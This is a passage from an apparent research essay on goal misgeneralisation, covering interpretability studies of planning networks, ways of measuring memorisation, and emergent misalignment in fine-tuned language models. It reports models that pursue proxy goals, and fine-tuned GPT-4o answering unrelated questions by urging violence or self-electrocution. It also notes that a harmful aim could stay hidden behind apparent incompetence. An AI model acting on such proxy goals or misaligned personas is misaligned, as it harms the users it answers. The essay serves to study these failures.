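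The procedure can work on levels much larger than those used in training, which were all 10 by 10. The researchers got the network to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the plan-extension kernels by 1.4 and replacing the final stage, which could handle only the original size. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random seeds. This is further evidence that training can settle on a common algorithm, in a task much closer to pursuing a goal than modular addition is.

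Planning has also emerged in a chess network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents the best future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.

### Whether the planner has a separate goal

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser, a network that pursues a learned objective through internal reasoning. Their evidence for internal planning is strong, but it is less clear whether the objective is a separate part of the network.

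In a network that plans how to push boxes onto red targets, part of the goal is fairly easy to locate. One set of weights detects the targets and starts routes there, and eight channels mainly record where the targets, boxes and agent are. If someone altered the weights to detect blue squares instead of red targets, the same planning procedure might push boxes onto the blue squares. That would show that where the boxes go can be changed without changing the skill of getting them there. But the planner would still only push boxes, because its path channels cannot represent most other outcomes.

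Other parts of the objective have no obvious location in the network. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each move, which should have taught it to value short routes. Yet the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because its kernels extend every route at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects the box to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer route. It is therefore fair to say that the agent ordinarily prefers short routes, but this preference comes from the timing of the search rather than a stored value.

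This complicates both sides of the dispute about goals. A network can search for a way to reach an outcome, rather than only match situations to familiar moves, but it can do so without a separate component that could hold any goal. We would expect this kind of planner if Millidge is right that narrow agents gain from specialising, because this network only had to push boxes onto targets.

### Bags of heuristics

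In 2024, several studies found networks that seemed to work without any overall algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues showed that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even". When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still solved many of these because other rules also supported the right answer.

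In the same study, the researchers looked for the cause of the model's mistakes. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant rules than the ones it got right, but those rules gave less total support to the right answer. The researchers also followed another model, Pythia 6.9B, through its training. Its rules accumulated gradually and, unlike in grokking, showed no sign of having replaced an earlier method.

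Later work blurs the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of these neurons are fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time. A neuron that responds to results such as 4, 9, 14 and 19 could help compute the final digit, even though it looks like an odd rule about remainders. One that responds to results from 200 to 290 could help compute the hundreds digit. The evidence comes from a small exploratory analysis, so this is still tentative. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama models mostly followed the same rules whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or computer code, although agreement was lower for division. The rules therefore seem to concern numbers rather than particular strings of text.

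Othello-GPT is a similar case. This transformer with 25 million parameters learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves in random games, without ever seeing a board. In 2024, researchers found a neuron that counted B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player had just moved to A4 and there were pieces on B4 and C4. This rule applies to only one part of the board and is sometimes wrong, but later layers correct the errors.

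Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In one layer, short sets of conditions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then disabled the neurons for a pattern of pieces that made a certain move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules matter, but in most cases the network had other ways of recognising the move. It also keeps an accurate internal record of the board, which the rules help to update and interpret.

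Rules that look unrelated when studied individually can therefore combine into a general skill, or even a model of the board. By the same reasoning, a network could steer consistently towards one outcome even if every neuron follows a narrow rule, so finding heuristics in single neurons does not show that the network lacks a goal.

### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose a problem with a known solution, so they could separate an algorithm from a heuristic exactly. The network receives a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, and must determine for each pair of points whether a path connects them.

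One solution starts from a table, A, with a 1 for every pair of points joined by a line and for every point paired with itself. The entry for points i and j in A<sup>k</sup>, the table multiplied by itself k times, counts the ways to get from i to j in k steps, where a step can also mean staying put. If the entry is above zero, a path of at most k lines connects the points. Each layer of the network can triple the distance covered, so L layers can handle paths of up to 3<sup>L</sup> lines, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. The researchers proved that simplified networks with no negative weights can't reliably go further.

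On random graphs, a network can also do well by just counting lines, because two points that each have many lines are probably connected by a path. This shortcut fails on a graph made of two separate clusters, each with lines between all its points, because every point has many lines but no path leads from one cluster to the other.

In the simplified network, each block of weights is the sum of two parts,

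aI + bJ,

where I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and J is a table of 1s. The first part combines information only between points with neighbours in common, and over several layers it computes the powers of A. The second adds up information from the whole graph and produces the shortcut. Training graphs with unconnected points push b down, because the shortcut predicts paths that don't exist. Connected graphs with paths longer than 3<sup>L</sup> push b up, because the algorithm can't follow such paths and the shortcut still gives the right answer. The balance between the two parts therefore depends on how many training graphs exceed the network's capacity.

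The effect also appeared in ordinary transformers. A two-layer network trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, its accuracy was close to zero, although no path exceeded its capacity of nine lines. When the researchers removed graphs with longer paths from the training data, the network learned to handle the chains. In the simplified network, a small share of training graphs beyond its capacity did little harm. Networks trained only on very easy graphs failed on longer paths that were still within their capacity.

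The network that failed on chains had not memorised its training graphs, since it answered new random ones correctly. Its shortcut is visible in the weights of the simplified network, but a low memorisation score would not have revealed it. Something similar might happen with goals, because developers who train an agent on tasks too hard for it to do in the intended way may reward a proxy that happens to predict success. Nobody has shown this for goals, and few goals have a known algorithm to compare the weights against.

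### A map and a compass

Research on how networks represent their surroundings has found a clearer separation between a network's knowledge and its goals. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best model, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the map the researchers drew from its journeys contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real street map.

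Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this model. They could read the taxi's position from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they edited the position encoded in that activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

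The impossible streets arose because the representations of thousands of intersections overlapped. On long journeys the signal for the current intersection could weaken, and the model would choose a turn that was legal at a different intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the share of the longest journeys that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%, while about 99.5% of turns remained legal. Removing a random part of the same size had no such effect. When they set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way with a typical error of 18 degrees.

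This is closer to a goal slot than anything in the maze network, because the researchers could change where the taxi went without damaging its knowledge of the streets. But the compass holds only a direction, which the model works out from a destination in its input. Other parts of the model also contribute to what an observer would call the goal of reaching the destination. One signals arrival, and activating it elsewhere made the taxi stop. Another affects how directly the taxi travels, and adjusting it shortened the average successful journey from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible route, although slightly fewer journeys reached the destination.

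*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that an agent's goal need not be completely encoded inside it, because the environment partly defines the goal. The taxi model fits this description, since its destination comes from outside and several internal parts work together to get it there.

Beckmann and colleagues used their measurements to compare models trained on different kinds of journeys. The table shows how often the researchers could reliably read the taxi's position, how closely the taxi followed a direction they set, and how well it did on two difficult tests.

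| Training journeys | Intersections read reliably | Error in following the compass | Journeys with no illegal turn | Success after forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest routes had learned which way to go but not much about where they were, so they failed when a detour took them off familiar routes. A smaller model trained on random walks also learned which way to go before it could locate itself precisely. A model can therefore learn a direction before it has the knowledge to follow it in new situations. If the same were true of a harmful aim, an agent could appear merely incompetent until its other abilities developed.

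### What decoding can miss

Language-model agents are harder to analyse. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

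The researchers trained probes, small models used to read information from a network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. But a probe that finds the goal square does not explain why the key attracts the agent, or show that the agent uses the information. In the Sokoban network, researchers could change the agent's next move only 20.7% of the time using earlier probes for its movements, compared with 53.2% using the matching path channels. The probes had also picked up channels that happened to be active at the same time.

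### What a circuit adds to a memorisation score

A memorisation score can help to show whether an agent will remain competent, but not whether it has learned the intended goal or a proxy. A circuit study can help with the second question because it tests which feature of the world the agent's behaviour depends on. Suppose developers can't build a level that separates the coin from the end of the level. They might still find the parts of the network that represent each and alter them one at a time. If the agent changed course only when they altered the representation of the end of the level, they would have good evidence of a proxy goal before it caused any trouble. The evidence would be weaker if the edit put the network in a state that no real situation could produce.

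Circuits can be useful even to researchers who don't fully understand them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that when a language model used many of the same units for problems in two formats, its ability was more likely to carry over from one to the other. The paper does not explain why this happens or identify the algorithm the units carry out. A developer could use such a result to estimate where a skill will generalise, but not to predict what an agent will use that skill for.

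The main danger is drawing a conclusion from the parts that are easiest to find. Someone who had found only the 11 cheese channels might have concluded that the mouse had learned the intended goal, yet it failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. Even in the Sokoban network, one of the best understood, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but a circuit like that could still leave out a part that matters only in rare situations. Failing to find a proxy goal is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one, unless researchers have also tested the known parts in situations where a proxy would make a difference.

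## Measuring memorisation and updating a prediction on it

The calculations so far assumed that an investigator could simply find out how much a network relies on memorisation. Researchers have several ways to measure this, none of them designed to reveal goals, and different methods can give conflicting results for the same network.

### Accuracy on new cases

The simplest measure of memorisation is the gap between accuracy on training cases and accuracy on held-out ones. The gap is nearly 100 percentage points for the network that stores a table of 3,000 sums, and zero for the one that adds by carrying.

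*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure this gap in agents. The game generates each level from a number, so experimenters can train an agent on as many levels as they like and test it on others. In the original version, the coin lay at the end of every level in both training and testing, so measuring the gap could not show whether an agent sought the coin or the end of the level.

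A small gap doesn't rule out memorisation either. Some of Doshi and colleagues' networks reproduced nearly all of their wrong training labels and still got nearly all the unseen sums right. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapted corrupted labels to agents by making part of the reward random. This tests whether an agent can memorise when there is no rule to learn, but doesn't measure how much it memorises under a normal reward.

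### Removing one example

A more direct approach is to train networks with and without a particular example and see how much difference it makes. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this definition:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

Suppose networks recognise a photograph of an oddly posed cat in 95% of training runs that include it and 20% of runs that leave it out. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. A typical cat photograph might score 0.02, because networks can learn to recognise it from the other photographs.

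Applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given example with those that weren't. They could then score every example in a dataset using only 2,000 to 4,000 runs in total. About 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3.

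Some of these were mislabelled or unrecognisable, but others helped networks to classify rare kinds of image. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The method therefore also counts as memorised some examples that help a network with new cases, which is not memorisation in the strict sense.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to documents. The resulting measure filters out common phrases and public knowledge, which a model would learn from other documents anyway. It can also miss a text that the model memorised from many copies, because removing one copy leaves the rest.

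### Extracting training text

Researchers can also give a language model the beginning of a training text and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the data contain more copies of the text, and when the prompt is longer.

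In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They took passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the probability that a model would produce the second 50 exactly when given the first 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, no passage came close to the threshold apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

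An average can hide large differences between books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.38% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

Extraction can also miss memorisation. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell fairly reliably from a model's error on a text whether it had been in the training data, although they could not extract any training text. They also found that successful extraction does not always mean memorisation. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, models completed unseen texts about as often as training texts, so general knowledge of language could explain the successful extractions. Cooper and colleagues' checks make that explanation unlikely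 for long passages from novels.

### Bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by how much a model helps to compress a text. If a model gives a text probability p, the text takes about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to encode. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns in the data. If a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the help of the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that text.

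The researchers measured the most a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. As they added strings, the amount a model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

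At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model with that many parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. If the rate holds for models far larger than those they measured it on, such a model can't have memorised most of its training text. When they trained models on real text, memorisation increased until the models were full, then decreased as the models began to generalise.

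Capacity sets only an upper limit on what a network stores. The 3,000 training sums contain about 23,000 bits, which would fit in roughly 6,400 parameters. A larger network could memorise them all, so if it learns to carry digits instead, the cause must be something other than lack of space.

### Compressed size during grokking

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how much information a network's weights contain by compressing them into a file. Compressing the weights directly works poorly because they contain a lot of noise from the random starting values and from training. The researchers therefore rounded the weights and replaced them with simpler approximations, as long as the network's error on its training data hardly changed. They then compressed the result with an ordinary compression program and kept the smallest file they could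 find. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from direct compression.

When the method was applied to networks learning arithmetic modulo 113, file size rose while a network memorised its training cases and fell as the network grokked. File size stayed high in networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty, and those networks never generalised.

The file size is only an upper limit on a network's complexity, since a better method might compress the network further. In theory, a small enough file would guarantee a low error rate on unseen cases from the same distribution, but none of these files was small enough to guarantee anything. Like the learning coefficient λ, file size describes the whole network, not its goal.

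### Separating weights by curvature

Changing a trained network's weights usually makes it perform worse, but some changes do more damage than others. Loss curvature measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move in a given direction. A single memorised example tends to have high curvature, because a small change to the weights can undo the memorisation.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that the pattern reverses when they averaged the curvature over many examples. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions in the weights, so changing the weights along one of them ruins the model's recall of that passage but barely affects the average error. A change along a direction that many texts depend on raises the error on all of them. The average loss therefore looks flat along the directions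 for memorised passages and curved along those for shared skills.

After researchers removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the share of memorised training passages it could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
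|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised some of its arithmetic, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Strictly, their method measures how widely a model uses each part of its weights, so a goal that affected behaviour only in rare situations might also be among the flat directions.

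Curvature has further limits as a measure of memorisation for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input, instead of the weights, in models that generate images. This measure could help identify when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

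OLMo's results show why a single memorisation score can mislead. The model recited stored passages, recalled facts and reasoned about logic, and these abilities depended on its weights in different ways, so a score based on recitation would be a poor measure of its reasoning.

### A worked prediction

Suppose every agent is either a memoriser, which depends mostly on stored cases, or a generaliser. Before measuring anything, an investigator gives an agent a 50% chance of being a memoriser. The numbers in this example are invented.

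| Outcome in a new situation | Memoriser | Generaliser | Before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coherent aim | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Proxy goal | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.385 |
| Intended goal | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.115 |

The last column is the average of the other two. For the proxy goal, it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.385.

If the measurement shows that the agent is a generaliser, the probability that it has no coherent aim falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The probability of the proxy goal nearly doubles, to 0.72, and that of the intended goal rises to 0.18. But the proxy goal only goes from being about 3.3 times as likely as the intended goal to 4 times as likely.

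The odds change so little because few memorisers pursue any goal. In the example, memorisers with a goal make up only 5% of all agents. If they all had the intended goal, the odds before measurement would be 0.36 to 0.14, or about 2.6. If they all had the proxy goal, the odds would be 0.41 to 0.09, or about 4.6. Learning that the agent generalises would move the odds to 4 in either case.

A real test would also misclassify some agents. Suppose 95% of generalisers pass a held-out test, and 20% of memorisers also pass because some test cases closely resemble training cases. An agent that passes then has an 83% chance of being a generaliser. The probability that it has no coherent aim is about 0.24, more than twice as high as with a perfect measurement, and the odds between the goals are about 3.8.

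Changing the training data could shift those odds much more. Suppose developers add situations in which the two goals require different actions, and generalisers then pursue the intended goal with probability 0.72 and the proxy with probability 0.18. The odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues shifted behaviour in this direction by varying the coin's position. An investigator who knew only that the agent was a generaliser could not tell which kind of training it had received.

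### When compression would reveal the goal

A measurement could provide more evidence about the goal if it distinguished between generalisers, and if compression systematically favoured one kind of goal. Suppose the investigator compresses a generaliser's weights and gets an unusually small file. If 80% of generalisers with the proxy goal have files that small, but only 20% of those with the intended goal do, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the proxy goal over the intended one by 0.8/0.2 = 4, raising them from 4 to 16. If the percentages are the other way round, the odds fall to 1. If small files are equally common with both goals, the odds stay at 4, however accurately the investigator measures file size.

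*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compression determines what a network learns. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a reliable clue. Its colour was a simpler clue that often matched the answer in training. A small watermark was a complicated clue that worked only for images from familiar sources.

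For each clue, the researchers added the bits needed to describe the rule that uses it to the bits needed to correct that rule's predictions on all the examples. As in the free-energy formula, the preferred rule switches from a simple one to a complicated, better-fitting one once there are enough examples. They estimated the bits needed to describe each rule from how much extra error a network made while learning to use that clue alone, so a clue that took few examples to learn counted as simple.

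Marty and colleagues calculated such switching points and compared them with the amounts of data at which ordinary networks switched from one clue to another. The correlation was 0.976. This is close to the test needed for the compression view, but it used clues in images instead of an agent's goals, and the real networks switched more gradually than the theory implied.

The results support the idea that compression helps determine what a network learns, but the kind of rule it favoured varied with the amount of data. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In another set-up, they relied on shape until they had enough data to justify the complexity of using the watermark. If goals behave similarly, a preference for compact solutions could favour the proxy in one training set and the intended goal in another. The investigator would have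 to estimate the 80% and 20% separately for each training set.

### How the three views fill in the table

The three views lead to different probabilities for a generaliser, and the next table gives illustrative values for each. The memoriser's probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The last column gives the odds of the proxy against the intended goal before and after the investigator learns that the agent is a generaliser.

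| View | No coherent aim | Proxy goal | Intended goal | Odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, if the proxy is simpler | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 9.5, then 18 |
| Compression, if the intended goal is simpler | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11, then 0.06 |
| Heuristics | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1, then 1 |
| Competence | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 3.3, then 4 |

On the compression view, one goal is already much more likely than the other before we measure memorisation. Most of the information about the goal comes from knowing which one is simpler, and learning that the agent generalises adds much less.

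On the heuristics view, many networks that handle new cases well have no single goal. The equal chances for the two goals are a placeholder, because the probabilities should depend on which training situations the new one resembles. On the competence view, 0.72 and 0.18 reflect how rarely training separated the goals and which features the network finds easy to learn. The investigator would have to estimate these two numbers from similar agents, because they can't be read off the memorisation score.

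### An experiment to estimate the probabilities

Experimenters could estimate these numbers by training many agents in mazes like Brown and Young's. They would classify an agent as having no coherent aim if it usually reached neither object within the 200 steps of a test game, or if its choices followed no consistent pattern. They would classify the others as pursuing whichever goal best explained their choices.

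The experimenters would need to vary memorisation and the training evidence about the goal separately. In some runs, they could change the number of different training mazes while keeping constant the share in which the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. In others, they could keep the number of mazes constant and change that share, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did. If they changed both at once, they could not tell whether an agent's goal had changed because the agent memorised less or because its training contained more evidence about the goal.

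Having fewer mazes would also make agents less skilful, which is another possible confusion. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, offer a way to increase memorisation without this side effect. They train language models to minimise

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss,

where the sharpened loss puts extra pressure on the model to be confident in the right answers to its training examples. In six models and five sets of questions, raising α from 0 to 1 improved performance on questions that the researchers had planted in the training data, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same. Experimenters would have to adapt the method to agents. It also only adds to the memorisation that ordinary training produces, so they would need another method, such as removing flat weight directions, to reduce it.

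In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got a randomly placed coin 55.50% of the time, and an agent trained in the usual way did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it was better at avoiding hazards. Agents can therefore get the coin by accident, and counting every coin as evidence of the intended goal would greatly overestimate how often they had learned it. A fairer test would put the two goals on separate routes, so that an agent could not reach one on the way to the other.

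The experiment would need many agents, because chance differences between runs can change what an agent pursues. If the true probability of the intended goal were 0.18, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 230 generalisers per training condition. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in total, so a study with several conditions would have to be a few times larger.

The experimenters could then compare agents trained on the same mazes. If more memorisation made agents aimless more often but did not change the odds between the two goals, that would support the competence view. If agents with smaller compressed files tended to pursue the goal that experimenters had independently measured as simpler, that would support the compression view. If many agents moved skilfully but changed their preferred object when the experimenters recoloured the walls, the table's single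 probability for each goal would be the wrong kind of estimate, as the heuristics view suggests.

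## Narrow and broad lessons in fine-tuned language models

Maze agents start from random weights, so they have to learn everything they value from their mazes. Developers of language models, by contrast, first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages and code. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of how it should behave. By then the model already has concepts such as honesty, sarcasm and villainy. Fine-tuning may mostly connect these concepts to the model's behaviour, and we may learn little about which concepts it connected by measuring how many fine-tuning examples the model memorised.

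### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which users asked for ordinary programming help and received code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the training set had 6,000 examples and that, in the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had registered in advance.

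The model could have fitted its training data by memorising the 6,000 replies, or by learning to write insecure code whenever someone asked for code. Neither would have changed its other answers. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The main difference between the two datasets was what the code implied about its writer. Both models had the same code to memorise, so a memorisation score would probably not have distinguished them.

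### Evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a text often requires a sense of who is writing it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Each example in this later training acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. A competent, ethical assistant would rarely slip security flaws into a customer's code, but might well write the same code for a teacher.

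Suppose that fine-tuning updated the model's picture of the Assistant by Bayes' rule, with the following invented numbers.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful in everything | 98.99% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 80% | 97.5% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.01% | 80% | 1.0% |

Two examples almost rule out the helpful character. The two malicious characters predict the examples equally well, so the broad one remains 100 times as likely as the narrow one, however many examples follow. That ratio comes from pretraining, because people who are malicious in general appear in human writing far more often than people who are kind in everything except code. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities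 would have barely changed.

The results of actual fine-tuning are less clear-cut. Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless even after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, so its character does not seem to have changed completely.

There is better evidence that the relevant concepts exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, read the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. These differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects about 650 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed the shared part from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no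 effect. Adding the shared part to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf did not obtain a model that had learned only the narrow lesson.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personas emerged early in the pretraining of the language model OLMo-3 7B and then stayed stable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web texts about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did, probably because they showed the Assistant behaving badly, whereas the web texts only described villains.

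### The search for a narrow solution

If a narrow solution fits the data as well as a broad one, a different training procedure might find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice while varying the schedule of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate again, which can move a network from one solution to another. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower error on the financial advice and better behaviour elsewhere. The largest difference between such runs shrank as they added test questions, and they found no strong example. Across most of their models and datasets, broad misbehaviour increased as the training error fell.

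The search was limited. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions. They also used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. But they cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training strengthens the more efficient circuit. In grokking, though, the less efficient circuit memorises, whereas a model that gives bad advice about all financial questions, and only those, has still generalised.

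Weight decay helps many small networks to replace memorised answers with a general algorithm, but it hardly affects how far bad behaviour spreads in language models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates in the two subjects were related by

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>out</sub>) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>in</sub>),

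where p<sub>in</sub> is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, p<sub>out</sub> is the rate on the other subject, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of questions on home repairs. At 90% on medicine, the figure for repairs would be about 61%.

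For each pair of subjects, different models fell on roughly the same line. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the strength of weight decay altered the slope β by at most 0.13. Stronger regularisation or shorter training mostly moved a model along the line, so it limited the broad lesson by weakening the narrow one. The choice of which layers to train mattered more. For the spread of unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery spread almost completely in both cases. When the researchers fitted the line without one model, it predicted that model's results well for flattery but only moderately well for unsafe advice, so a developer could use it for a rough estimate.

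### Closeness to the training examples

A rival to the persona explanation is that models misbehave on questions that resemble the ones in their fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance before fine-tuning by averaging the model's internal activity on the training questions and calculating how far each of 822 test questions was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to questions closer to the average, with a mean correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or vice versa, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though their content stayed the same.

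When the researchers instead prompted the original model to act evil, closeness to the training data had almost no average effect, although results varied widely between models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but weaker evidence against personas in general. An instruction to be evil applies to every question, while a character the model has only seen giving bad medical advice might appear mainly when a question sounds like a request for advice.

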